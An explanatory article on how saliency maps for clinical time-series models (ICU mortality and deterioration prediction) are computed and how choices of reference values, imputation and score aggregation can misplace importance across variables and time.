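# Saliency maps for clinical prediction models: how they misplace importance across measurements and time

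## What a saliency map of a patient's record is and how it is computed

A saliency map, or attribution map, is a grid of scores that estimates how much each part of an input mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. The technique in its present form comes from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) scored each pixel of a photograph by how much a small change in it would alter the model's output. In medicine, the input is often a patient's record over time, and the prediction is a risk, such as the risk of dying in intensive care. The map has a score for every measurement at every time, and a clinician or developer can use it to see what the risk estimate was based on.

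Saliency maps are easy to produce but hard to check, because a clinician looking at a real patient's map has no known correct answer to compare it with. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built artificial records in which they knew where the useful information was, and found that most combinations of model and saliency method failed to locate it.

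### The record as a grid

A hospital database stores measurements as a long list, one line per value. Most models require a grid with a row for each variable and a column for each time step, which may cover an hour or five minutes. Each cell holds the value of one variable at one time step. Ismail and colleagues write the value of variable $i$ at time step $t$ as $x_{i,t}$, and the score that the saliency map assigns to that cell as $R_{i,t}$.

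Researchers in this area often use two sources of patient records, MIMIC and HiRID. MIMIC comes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Studies use both MIMIC-III, which has about 40,000 intensive-care stays, and its successor, MIMIC-IV. HiRID covers more than 33,000 intensive-care admissions at Bern University Hospital, with most vital signs recorded every two minutes.

Building the grid changes the data. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) kept the last value in each five-minute interval of the HiRID data and carried it forward until a new one arrived, so many cells hold a copy of an older measurement.

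A constructed patient will make the later arithmetic concrete. For simplicity, nurses measure three variables every hour for six hours:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate (mmol/l) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Heart rate (beats/min) | 80 | 112 | 96 | 84 | 98 | 120 |
| Potassium (mmol/l) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues receive too little oxygen, rises steeply at hour 6. The heart rate jumps at hour 2, settles, and climbs again. Potassium stays normal throughout.

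### One prediction, or one at every step

Some models make a single prediction after a fixed window, while others update their prediction as the record grows. *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (2017) introduced a MIMIC-III benchmark with tasks of both kinds. *Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning for Online Clinical Time-Series Applications* (2024) describes two of them: predicting from the first 48 hours whether the patient will die during the stay, and predicting every hour whether death is approaching.

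The HiRID benchmark has the same split. Its mortality task calls for one prediction 24 hours after admission. Its circulatory-failure task calls for a prediction every five minutes of whether failure will begin within the next 12 hours, where failure means lactate above 2 mmol/l together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or a drug that supports the circulation. (The original HiRID study, *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), looked 8 hours ahead.)

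A prediction made once has one map, but a prediction renewed at every step has a new map each time, one column wider than the last. Yèche and colleagues label up to seven days of a stay, which is 2,016 steps. The constructed patient's fast heart rate at hour 2 would receive one score in the map for hour 2, another in the map for hour 3, and so on. The definition of a map doesn't require those scores to agree.

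### How three kinds of model read time

A recurrent network processes the columns in order. After each one, it updates an internal state, a list of numbers that summarizes the stay so far. The most common version, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), has gates that control how much of the old state to keep. Information from hour 2 can affect a prediction at hour 6 only if the updates in between preserve it.

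In a temporal convolutional network, small filters slide along the time axis, each combining a few columns. Later layers combine the results, so the last layer draws on a long stretch of the record. A transformer connects time steps directly, so hour 2 can feed into hour 6 without passing through hours 3 to 5. For each step, it computes attention weights, which set how much each of the other steps contributes to the next computation.

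The three models have similar predictive accuracy. On the HiRID mortality task, Yèche and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.903 for the LSTM, 0.897 for the convolutional network and 0.908 for the transformer. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived; 0.5 is chance.) A hospital could reasonably pick any of them, and the computation it would have to explain would be rather different depending on its choice.

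### A mortality map from 2026

*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of such a map. Its LSTM predicts death in intensive care from a table with 16 rows and 48 hourly columns. Eleven rows hold values that change over time, including blood pressure, creatinine and the doses of four drugs that raise blood pressure. The other five hold age, an index of chronic illness and the type of admission.

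In the map, a red cell raised the predicted risk, a blue cell lowered it and a white cell had little effect. Adding up a row gives a variable's overall effect, and adding up a column gives an hour's. For one MIMIC patient who died, with a predicted risk of 95%, the red cells cluster at the right-hand edge, where mean arterial pressure fell from 75 to 52 mmHg while the patient was receiving norepinephrine, one of the four drugs. For a survivor with a predicted risk of 1%, a recovering blood pressure appears in blue.

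The map's colours come from Integrated Gradients, with occlusion and a Shapley-value method as cross-checks. The three methods agreed strongly for mortality predictions. But occlusion hid whole variables, so its agreement supports the map's choice of variables more than its choice of hours.

Pardo and colleagues intend the prediction to refresh every hour, but they trained and mainly tested the mortality model on the last 48 hours of each stay, and drew the maps for that window. On MIMIC-IV, the model's AUROC falls from 0.965 for that window to 0.789 for one ending 72 hours earlier. Training only on final windows can teach a model to rely on the latest hours, which may partly explain the red edge on the maps. The study used past records, and there has not yet been a trial with clinicians in a working unit.

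### Five ways to compute the scores

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for the patient's grid $x$, and let $x'$ be a grid of reference values that stand for "no information". Sarpong and Commey (2026) put most of the common methods into one notation in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and this notation also applies to the cells of a grid.

**Gradient.** The score is the slope of the output with respect to one cell:

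$$R_{i,t} = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{i,t}}$$

The gradient is how fast the predicted risk would change if one value in the record rose slightly. Simonyan and colleagues took its absolute value, which discards whether the risk would rise or fall. The gradient also describes only small changes around the patient's actual value. If a model's predicted risk levels off once lactate passes 4 mmol/l, a patient with a lactate of 8 mmol/l gets a gradient of zero for lactate, even though lactate made the risk high.

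**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed this method around that defect:

$$R_{i,t} = (x_{i,t}-x'_{i,t})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,t}}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients moves the whole record in a straight line from the reference values $x'$ to the patient's values $x$. It averages the slope of the prediction $f$ with respect to each cell along the way, then multiplies that average by the cell's total change to get the cell's score. The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the patient's prediction and the reference prediction. In practice, software approximates the average using about 20 to 300 steps along the line.

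**Occlusion, or ablation.** Replace a cell, or a group of cells $p$, with reference values and record the change:

$$R_p = f(x) - f(x_{p \to x'})$$

The score for part of a record is how much the predicted risk drops when that part is removed. Zeiler and Fergus did this with patches of an image in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). For time series, Ismail and colleagues use "occlusion" for replacing a continuous region and "ablation" for replacing single inputs or chosen groups of them.

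**Shapley values.** Occlusion removes a cell while everything else stays in place. A Shapley value considers every possible set $S$ of other cells that could already be present:

$$R_c = \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{c\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{c\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ cells, $c$ is the cell to score, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the cells in $S$ are known, for example with reference values in all the others. The result is the average effect of revealing $c$ on the model's output, taken over all orders in which the cells could be revealed. An exact answer needs $2^d$ evaluations, which is infeasible for a 16-by-48 grid, so software estimates it from a sample of subsets. Even with sampling, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that explaining 137,778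 mortality predictions with Kernel SHAP, a popular sampling method, would take 300 hours.

**Attention weights.** These are numbers that the model computes anyway, and a researcher can simply plot them. Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, added an attention layer in front of an LSTM, with a separate set of weights for each variable $k$:

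$$a_k = \mathrm{softmax}(W_k x_k)$$

The vector $x_k$ holds the variable's values over 14 days, $W_k$ holds numbers learned in training, and the softmax function turns the result into positive weights that sum to one. Each weight then multiplies the measurement for its day. Every variable therefore has the same total weight over the stay, even one that the rest of the network ignores. Attention weights can also be a poor guide to what drives a prediction for other reasons, and some methods, including one that Fan and colleagues tested, combine them with gradients.

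A toy model shows how far the first four methods can differ. Suppose it uses only two cells of the constructed patient's record:

$$f = 0.10 + 0.30 \times \frac{\text{lactate}_6-1}{3} \times \frac{\text{heart rate}_6-80}{40}$$

With reference values of 1.0 for lactate, 80 for heart rate and 4.0 for potassium, the reference risk is 10% and the patient's risk is 40%. The methods have 30 percentage points to explain, and these are their scores for hour 6:

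| Method | Lactate | Heart rate | Potassium | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 per mmol/l | 0.0075 per beat/min | 0 | none (units differ) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Occlusion, one cell at a time | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Shapley values | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 |

All four methods correctly assign potassium zero importance. The gradient is larger for lactate only because one unit of lactate is a much bigger step than one heartbeat per minute; rescaling the variables before training, as is usual, would change the ratio. Occlusion counts the joint effect twice, since removing either cell eliminates it. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both split the joint effect evenly here, but they do not always match. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. If the first input rises from 0 to 1 and the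 second from 0 to 3, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to the first, while Shapley values attribute half to each. All these results are calculated correctly, but they differ because each method defines importance differently. Choosing different reference values would change most of them again.

Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all have signs, and so does the gradient unless someone takes its absolute value. Attention weights have no sign, so, as Kaji and colleagues point out, a high weight does not show whether the variable raised or lowered the risk. The sign also means different things in different methods. Suppose a patient has dangerously low blood pressure and the model treats higher pressure as lower risk. The gradient is negative because a rise in pressure would lower the predicted risk. The Integrated Gradients score is positive because the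 actual pressure, which is below the reference, raised the predicted risk. If both maps used the same colour rule, that cell would be blue on the gradient map and red on the Integrated Gradients map.

### Faithful to the model, or plausible to a doctor

A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what the model uses, and clinically plausible if it agrees with medical knowledge. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, made a similar distinction between how accurately an explanation describes the model and how well it convinces people, and argued that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

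A saliency map can describe a model correctly and still mislead a reader who takes it as a medical explanation. Doctors give norepinephrine to patients whose blood pressure is failing, so in hospital records the patients who receive it die more often. A model can learn to treat the drug as a sign of severe illness, and a faithful map will then show it as raising the predicted risk. A reader could wrongly conclude that the drug itself endangers patients. A map that highlighted only lactate and blood pressure would look more sensible to a doctor but would hide the model's use of norepinephrine.

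Kaji and colleagues found this pattern in models trained on MIMIC-III. They withheld troponin, the blood test that defined a heart attack in their data, from the heart-attack model. In an example patient, the model's attention on the day of the attack centred on nitroglycerin, a drug that doctors give for heart attacks and angina. For a patient with sepsis, the attention centred on an antibiotic and a stomach-protecting drug. Kaji and colleagues concluded that a model built on such inputs would "simply reflect the clinician's previous assessments back at them". This evidence is only suggestive, because they did not remove the drugs to see whether the predictions changed. If the maps were faithful, though, their odd appearance was useful because it exposed a weakness in the models.

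Faithfulness and plausibility therefore need separate tests. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness by removing the highest-scored measurements and recording how much the prediction changed. For plausibility, they checked whether the highest-scored measurements were severe under SOFA, a standard score of organ failure.

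Pardo and colleagues mixed tests of plausibility with tests of faithfulness. One of their automatic checks requires that, when a patient died with low blood pressure while on blood-pressure drugs, the map marks those variables as raising the risk. This check tests plausibility, because a faithful map would fail it if the model ignored the drugs, while a method that marked those variables as raising the risk for every patient would pass.

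## Choosing the output, the reference values and the treatment of missing measurements

Two analysts can apply the same method to the same model and the same patient and get different maps, because each has to choose which of the model's outputs to explain, which reference values to compare the patient with, how to fill in missing measurements, and how to add up the importance scores for display. Published studies make these choices differently and often don't report all of them.

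### Which output to explain

A model that predicts death usually computes the log-odds of death, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then converts them into a probability $p$. An analyst can compute a saliency map from either. *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2019) explained the predicted probability for MIMIC-III patients. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) plotted each variable's contribution to risk on a log scale.

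The choice between probability and log-odds matters most when the predicted risk is very high or very low. A finding that raises the risk from 10% to 40% adds 0.30 to the probability and 1.79 to the log-odds. One that raises it from 95% to 99% adds only 0.04 to the probability, but 1.65 to the log-odds. The second finding would be almost white on a probability map and nearly as red as the first on a log-odds map. A clinician will probably find a change in probability easier to interpret, but a probability map shows very little for a patient who is already at 95%.

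Switching between log-odds and probability can also reorder the cells. The gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the log-odds times $p(1-p)$. In the plain gradient method, this factor is the same for every cell, so the ranking doesn't change. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path on which $p$ changes, so cells that affect the output at different points on the path can get different weights and change rank.

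When there are only two possible outcomes, such as survival and death, the probability map for one is the map for the other with the colours reversed. A model with more outcomes has a separate map for each, and combining them can mislead. Phetrittikun, Suvirat and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of Acid-Base and Potassium Imbalances in Intensive Care Patients*, predicted nine conditions, including low and high potassium, and added the Shapley scores across conditions for one display. A low potassium result should raise the predicted risk of low potassium and lower the predicted risk of high potassium, so its scores can cancel in the sum even though it matters to both predictions.

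### Reference values

Suppose a model's predicted risk rises by 0.02 for each extra heartbeat per minute, and the patient's heart rate is 95. For a model this simple, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all multiply the slope by the distance from the reference value $x'$:

$$R = 0.02 \times (95 - x')$$

For the same patient and model, the score is +0.30 and the cell is red when the reference is a mean heart rate of 80, but the score is −0.20 and the cell is blue when the mean is 105. With a reference of 95, the score would be zero, although the model would rely on heart rate just as much.

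Sundararajan and colleagues advised developers to pick a reference that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero. Their example for images is a black picture. A medical equivalent is hard to find because every heart rate, including zero, means something. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) makes this point about prostate cancer patients and uses the average patient in the training data instead.

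Many analysts use the average patient as the reference without deciding to. Before training, they usually standardise each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A grid of zeros then represents a patient with the cohort's average value for every variable, not an empty record, and in intensive care that patient is ill. Zhang and colleagues scaled their data so that zero was the median of adults who had spent at least 48 hours in hospital, and 9.3% of the admissions in their training and validation data ended in death. If the average heart rate on a unit is 105, a map with this reference will colour a rate of 95 blue, as reassuring. That is correct as a comparison with other patients on the unit, but not if the reader takes blue to mean healthy.

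A grid of zeros can also mix different kinds of reference value. *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport* (Kapur, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 1,519 journeys by a London team that moves critically ill children between hospitals. Its transformers predict whether a child's breathing or circulation will deteriorate in the next 15 minutes. Heart rate and blood pressure were converted to z-scores, but oxygen saturation was scaled as (SpO₂ − 97)/6. Zero is therefore an average blood pressure but a healthy oxygen saturation, 97%. The main text does not give the reference values for the Integrated Gradients maps. If these are zeros, the maps compare blood pressure with its average and oxygen saturation with a healthy reading, so a red cell does not mean quite the same thing for both.

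A poor reference can erase the sign of disease from the saliency map. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where disease can appear as an absence of the normal pressure waves. A reference of zeros has no pressure waves either, so the term $(x - x')$ in Integrated Gradients, and therefore the score, is close to zero in the diseased region.

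Geiger and colleagues propose a healthy version of the same patient as the reference. It should give a neutral prediction, look like a real medical image and differ from the patient's own image as little as possible. They produced such references with two kinds of image-generating model and tested them on oesophageal recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans, measuring how much of the total importance fell outside the region that annotators had marked as diseased:

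| Reference | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Average of healthy images | 81% | 91% | 83% |
| Healthy version of the same patient (better of two generators) | 72% | 85% | 60% |

The individual references did best, but even with them most of the importance fell outside the marked region. For brain scans, the average healthy image was considerably worse than zeros, so a healthy reference isn't necessarily a good one. The test also measures agreement with annotators, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. When Geiger and colleagues tried removing high-scoring pixels instead, they could not tell whether the prediction dropped because the pixels mattered or because the altered images looked unrealistic. Tests on patient records have the same problem. Geiger and colleagues also found that the one earlier method to use such references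 for tabular medical records had been introduced without comparing them with other references.

Another option is to compute scores against many reference patients and average them, as the Expected Gradients method does. This avoids relying on a single arbitrary patient, but the average can hide disagreement between references. In the heart-rate example, references of 80 and 105 give scores of +0.30 and −0.20, which average to +0.05 and produce an almost white cell. Showing both maps would be more informative. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) did this for recordings of brain activity, using zeros as one reference and random noise with the training data's mean and variance as the other.

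### Cells that nobody measured

Suppose a laboratory measures a lactate of 4.0 mmol/l at 06:00 and the next sample is at noon. An hourly grid that carries values forward will have 4.0 in six cells, from 06:00 to 11:00, but only the first is a measurement. If the high lactate adds 0.30 to the predicted risk, where the map shows that 0.30 depends on how the model uses the copies. If the model averages the six cells, each gets a score of 0.05. If it uses only the latest column, the whole 0.30 appears at 11:00, five hours after the blood sample. If it responds only when all six values are high, hiding any one cell removes the effect, so occlusion gives every cell 0.30, for a total of 1.80. A clinician who sees a high score at 11:00 could look for an event at that hour, even though nobody measured lactate then.

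Phetrittikun and colleagues had this problem on a larger scale. Their grid had a column for every 15 minutes over 12 hours, and they carried values forward, even from before the patient reached intensive care, so one laboratory result could fill all 48 columns. For display, they added up the Shapley scores of all time steps that held the same value. This is sensible because it returns the importance to the measurement. Adding scores works for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients because their scores sum to the change in the prediction. With occlusion, an analyst should instead hide all the copies at once.

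Kapur and colleagues recorded most vital signs every second. For those measured less often, including blood pressure from an inflatable cuff, they carried the last reading forward. Cuff pressure was the most important input to their model of respiratory deterioration. They suggest that this reflects the close link between breathing and circulation, which may be right. But a monitor inflates the cuff only every few minutes, so most of the cuff pressure values used for that ranking are copies of earlier readings. The ranking is evidence that the model uses cuff pressure, but it gives little evidence of when the pressure mattered.

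Some studies instead fill the gaps with a straight line between measurements, which moves information backwards in time. If a patient's lactate was 1.0 at hour 1 and 4.0 at hour 6, with nothing in between, interpolation fills in 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4. The map can then show danger growing steadily from hour 2, based on a result that did not exist until hour 6, which makes its timing harder to trust. Zhang and colleagues interpolated in this way. This gave their model no unfair advantage, because it made its prediction only after 48 hours, when all the values were in. The model predicted mortality better with interpolation (AUROC 0.867) than with median values (0.849).

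When there is no earlier value to carry forward, analysts often insert the mean. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* that, in the simplest case of a linear model with one input, a value filled in this way has a Shapley value of exactly zero. The Shapley value is $\beta(z - \bar{x})$, where $\beta$ is the model's slope, $z$ the patient's value and $\bar{x}$ the mean, and the filled-in $z$ equals $\bar{x}$. A white cell can therefore mean that the patient's value was average or missing.

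Chen and colleagues trained a model whose learned curve for each variable can be plotted directly, without a saliency method. One input was the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood; low values are dangerous. Doctors had skipped the test for 60% of the patients, often because those patients seemed to be breathing well, and their records contained the mean, 323.6, instead. The model learned that a ratio of about 323 meant low risk, while values just above and below it meant higher risk. A patient with a measured ratio of 323 would therefore get a falsely reassuring prediction, and a faithful saliency map would colour that cell blue, for lower risk.

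In a pneumonia data set, Chen and colleagues found that 91% of patients had a zero in place of a missing heart rate. Nobody had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, apparently because staff had written down only abnormal ones. The model gave its lowest risk to a heart rate of zero and added 0.22 to the risk score for rates in the normal range. More elaborate ways of filling gaps did not solve the problem. For the P/F ratio, two methods that estimate a missing value from the patient's other data inserted values that were too low for patients who were probably healthy.

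Accuracy does not reliably show which filling method gives the best map. Vo and colleagues deleted values at random from complete data sets, filled them in by several methods, and compared the resulting Shapley values with those from a linear model of the complete data. On Californian housing data with 20% of values missing, missForest had the lowest prediction error (0.174), but DIMV, with an error of 0.239, gave Shapley values slightly closer to the originals. *The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers* simulated data in which all the variables mattered equally, then compared pairs of models that both classified well, one trained on well-filled data and the other on poorly filled data. According to Vo and colleagues' summary, the poorly filled data produced misleading importance scores.

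Evidence from clinical data is more limited and more mixed. In *Mission imputable*, filling in missing values left the ranking of variables for diagnosing COVID-19 consistent but shifted the ranking for predicting deterioration. In *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026), which covers hospitals that lack whole groups of variables, filling in the gaps before computing Shapley values produced squared errors up to 3.1 times those of methods that don't fill them in. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports that heart disease ranked only 12th by Shapley values but 4th and 3rd by two other methods, and attributes this to the median values that filled many of the other columns. That explanation is an interpretation, since the three methods also measure different things. None of these studies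 examined hour-by-hour maps, where carried-forward values add the timing problem.

Many models also receive a missingness indicator, an extra input that is 1 if the value was measured and 0 if not. It often helps, because doctors choose tests based on the patient's condition. In *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis*, indicators raised the AUROC of three models by 0.025 to 0.096, and several ranked among the important inputs. Kapur and colleagues gave their model 18 values and 18 indicators at each time step. About 64% of the children had no pressure reading from a line in an artery. Having such readings was associated with predictions of deterioration, probably because doctors insert these lines in the sickest children.

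An indicator adds a second row to the map for the same variable, and an analyst has to show it, add it to the first or leave it out. If the combined row for arterial pressure is red, the pressure may have been dangerous, or the model may have reacted to the presence of an arterial line. The choice of reference values can also exclude the indicator without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues compared each patient with one who had the same tests at the same times but median results. The indicators are identical for the two patients, so they score zero and the map covers only the results. *BiPETE* (2025), a model that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from health records, likewise uses a reference with blank medical codes but the patient's own visit dates. Such references are reasonable for studying results or diagnoses alone, but the map cannot show whether a model relies on the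 doctor's decision to order a test.

### Signed and absolute sums

A map with thousands of columns is too large to read cell by cell, so analysts add up the scores in each row. Suppose a variable scores +0.4 at one hour and −0.4 at another. Its signed sum is 0, and its absolute sum, which ignores the minus sign, is 0.8. Neither number is enough to tell the following cases apart:

| Scores at two hours | Signed sum | Absolute sum |
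|---|---|---|
| +0.4 and −0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| +0.4 and +0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.4 and −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Signed sums can make a variable that strongly moved the prediction in both directions look like one the model ignored, because its positive and negative contributions cancel. Kapur and colleagues chose absolute Integrated Gradients for this reason, arguing that vital signs fluctuate and can push the predicted risk up at one moment and down at the next.

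Absolute scores don't show whether a variable raised or lowered the predicted risk, though, and this affects how Kapur and colleagues read their own results. In one example, their model put the probability of circulatory deterioration at 0.18, and the child remained stable. They write that the model's "assurance of stability" came largely from blood pressure, carbon dioxide in the breath and heart rate. Absolute scores can't support that, because they are equally consistent with blood pressure having raised the risk to 0.18 from a lower value. They also compared rankings between positive and negative predictions, but this doesn't recover the direction either, since a variable can rank high in a high-risk prediction because it lowered the risk.

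Summing absolute scores also makes noisy variables look more important. Kapur and colleagues' model uses 15 minutes of data at one-second intervals, or 900 columns. If a variable's scores alternate between +0.001 and −0.001 across all of them, the absolute sum is 0.9, more than twice that of a variable with a single clear score of +0.4. Absolute scores also no longer add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the reference prediction, so a reader can't use that total to check them.

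The order of summing and taking absolute values also affects the result. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* describes adding each patient's signed scores over 12 hours, then taking the absolute value and averaging across patients. The variable with +0.4 and −0.4 gets 0 under this procedure, but 0.8 if the absolute values are taken first. Both procedures produce a bar chart of "mean absolute importance". Showing the positive and negative sums separately, as +0.4 and −0.4, would avoid the problem but would require one more bar per variable.

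### What to report with a map

Three studies of critically ill patients show how much a reader may have to guess:

| Setting | Zhang and colleagues | Kapur and colleagues | Wang, Bai and Jin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Probability | Absent from main text | Probability |
| Reference values | Median results at the patient's own test times | Absent from main text | Sample of training patients, size unknown |
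| Missing values | Interpolation and indicators | Carrying forward, or zero, with indicators | Carrying forward, interpolation and indicators |
| Scores over time | One score per measurement, with sign | Absolute scores | Combined within sliding windows |

The third column refers to *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress*, a study of patients on ventilators.

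A reader needs all four settings, along with the time of the prediction and the model's output for the reference values. The reference values should be in clinical units, because a reader who doesn't know the scaling can't interpret "zero". The map should mark which cells hold real measurements, and the caption should explain the colour scale and what happened to the scores of any missingness indicators. Zhang and colleagues made bar heights follow the logarithm of the score, which makes small scores visible, but a bar twice as tall no longer stands for twice the importance. To reproduce the map, another analyst would also need the number of steps for Integrated Gradients, or the number of reference patients and sampled subsets for Shapley values.

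Most of this fits in a short caption. For the patient with the rising lactate and the toy model from earlier, it could read:

> This map shows Integrated Gradients attributions (50 steps) for the predicted probability at hour 6. The patient's predicted risk is 40%, compared with 10% for a reference with lactate 1.0 mmol/l, heart rate 80 beats/min and potassium 4.0 mmol/l at every hour. All cells are measurements, and the model has no missingness indicators. Red marks values that raised the risk and blue marks values that lowered it, on a linear colour scale. Row totals keep their signs and add up to 30 percentage points.

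## Why all measurements taken at the same time can look important

A map with a complete caption can still highlight the wrong cells. The constructed patient's lactate and heart rate both rise at hour 6, while potassium stays at a normal 4.2 mmol/l. Many saliency maps would also highlight the potassium cell at hour 6, because it shares a column with two cells that matter. This error, over-weighting within a time step, appears on a map as a vertical stripe. The main evidence for it comes from the 2020 benchmark of artificial records by Ismail and colleagues.

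### Seventy artificial data sets

Each record in the benchmark is a grid of 50 variables and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. Ismail and colleagues filled the grid with random noise and then planted a signal in some of the cells. In most designs they added 1 to those cells if the record belonged to the positive class and subtracted 1 if it belonged to the negative class. A model had to tell the two classes apart after seeing the whole record. The cells with the signal are the informative ones, and a good map should highlight them. There were ten designs:

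| Designs | Where the informative cells are |
|---|---|
| Middle box; moving box | In a block covering more than 35% of the grid, in the same place for every record or in a different place each time |
| Small versions of both | In a block covering less than 10% of the grid |
| Rare time, fixed or moving | In most variables, but only for a few time steps (less than 5% of the grid) |
| Rare variable, fixed or moving | In a few variables, for most time steps (less than 5% of the grid) |
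| Position in time; position among variables | In a place that itself determines the class, whatever the values |

Each design was combined with seven kinds of background noise, giving 70 data sets. In the simplest kind, each value is drawn independently from a normal distribution. In others, the values follow a wave, or each value depends on the one before. The 50 variables are always independent of one another, unlike a patient's measurements, which are related in ways that cause further problems.

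Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM, a temporal convolutional network, a transformer and an LSTM variant with input-cell attention, which can draw on inputs from several time steps at once. They applied ten saliency methods to these models. Five were the gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, ablation and sampled Shapley values. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the record, and DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity in the network with its activity on a reference record. Two others combine Shapley values with gradients or with DeepLIFT, and the last, permutation, swaps values between records. They reported results only for models with an accuracy above 95%, so poor classification can't explain poor maps.

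### Right time steps, wrong variables

Ismail and colleagues judged the maps by precision and recall, both weighted by the cells' scores. Precision is the share of the highlighted cells' total score that belongs to informative cells. Recall is the share of the informative cells' total score that belongs to highlighted cells. Suppose two informative cells score 5 and 1, a noise cell scores 4, and the map highlights the cells scoring 5 and 4. Precision is then 5/9, or 56%, and recall is 5/6, or 83%. Missing an informative cell with a score near zero barely lowers this version of recall.

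They also calculated both measures separately for variables and for time steps. A variable counted as informative if it carried a signal at any time, and a time step counted as informative if any variable carried a signal then. The maps did better on time steps than on variables. For variables, recall was very high and precision very low, which is what a map of vertical stripes would produce. If 10 of 50 variables are informative and a map gives all 50 the same score, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%.

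In the example maps for the rare-time data, the methods highlighted the correct time steps but could not separate the informative variables from the others. This failure is fairly mild because most variables in those steps are informative. The rare-variable data are a harder test because only a few variables carry the signal, and many combinations of model and method failed to identify them.

The choice of model affected precision and recall more than the choice of saliency method did. For the temporal convolutional network, precision also depended on whether the signal moved. With the plain gradient, the area under the precision curve was 0.328 when the large box stayed in the middle of the grid and 0.229 when it moved.

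As a control, Ismail and colleagues took the scores from a real map and shuffled them among the cells. In many cases the real maps were not much better than the shuffled ones. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, published averages for the same ten designs. This table shows how far two of the methods exceeded a random map, measured by the areas under the precision and recall curves:

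| Model | Precision, gradient | Precision, Integrated Gradients | Recall, gradient | Recall, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.083 | −0.017 | 0.062 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.075 | 0.185 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.106 | 0.233 | 0.125 | 0.191 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | 0.061 | 0.102 | 0.182 |

The LSTM's precision is worse than random. But these figures are for individual cells, so they don't distinguish maps that highlight the wrong variable from maps that highlight the wrong time.

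The 2020 benchmark also included a deletion test. Ismail and colleagues replaced the highest-scored cells with new noise from the process that had generated the record, so the altered records still resembled the training data. Whichever saliency method scored the cells, this reduced the LSTM's accuracy about as much as replacing random cells. The methods that caused the steepest drops in accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep drop wasn't a sign of a good map. On the moving-box data, replacing the cells that the gradient ranked highest barely reduced the convolutional network's accuracy (the area under the accuracy curve was 95 out of 100). The signal was in so many cells that the network could lose many of them and still classify the record.

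### Images, single series and many variables

The same saliency methods often work well on photographs, so Ismail and colleagues treated the records as images. They trained an ordinary image network on the middle-box data and compared its gradients with those of the temporal convolutional network. The image network's highest scores were for cells that were in both an informative row and an informative column, while the temporal network's scores depended mostly on the column.

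They also varied the number of variables while keeping the data the same. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels can be treated as a series of 28 variables over 28 steps, 2 variables over 392 steps, or a single variable over 784 steps. The maps were legible for the image network and for the single long series, but harder to read with 28 variables and even with only two.

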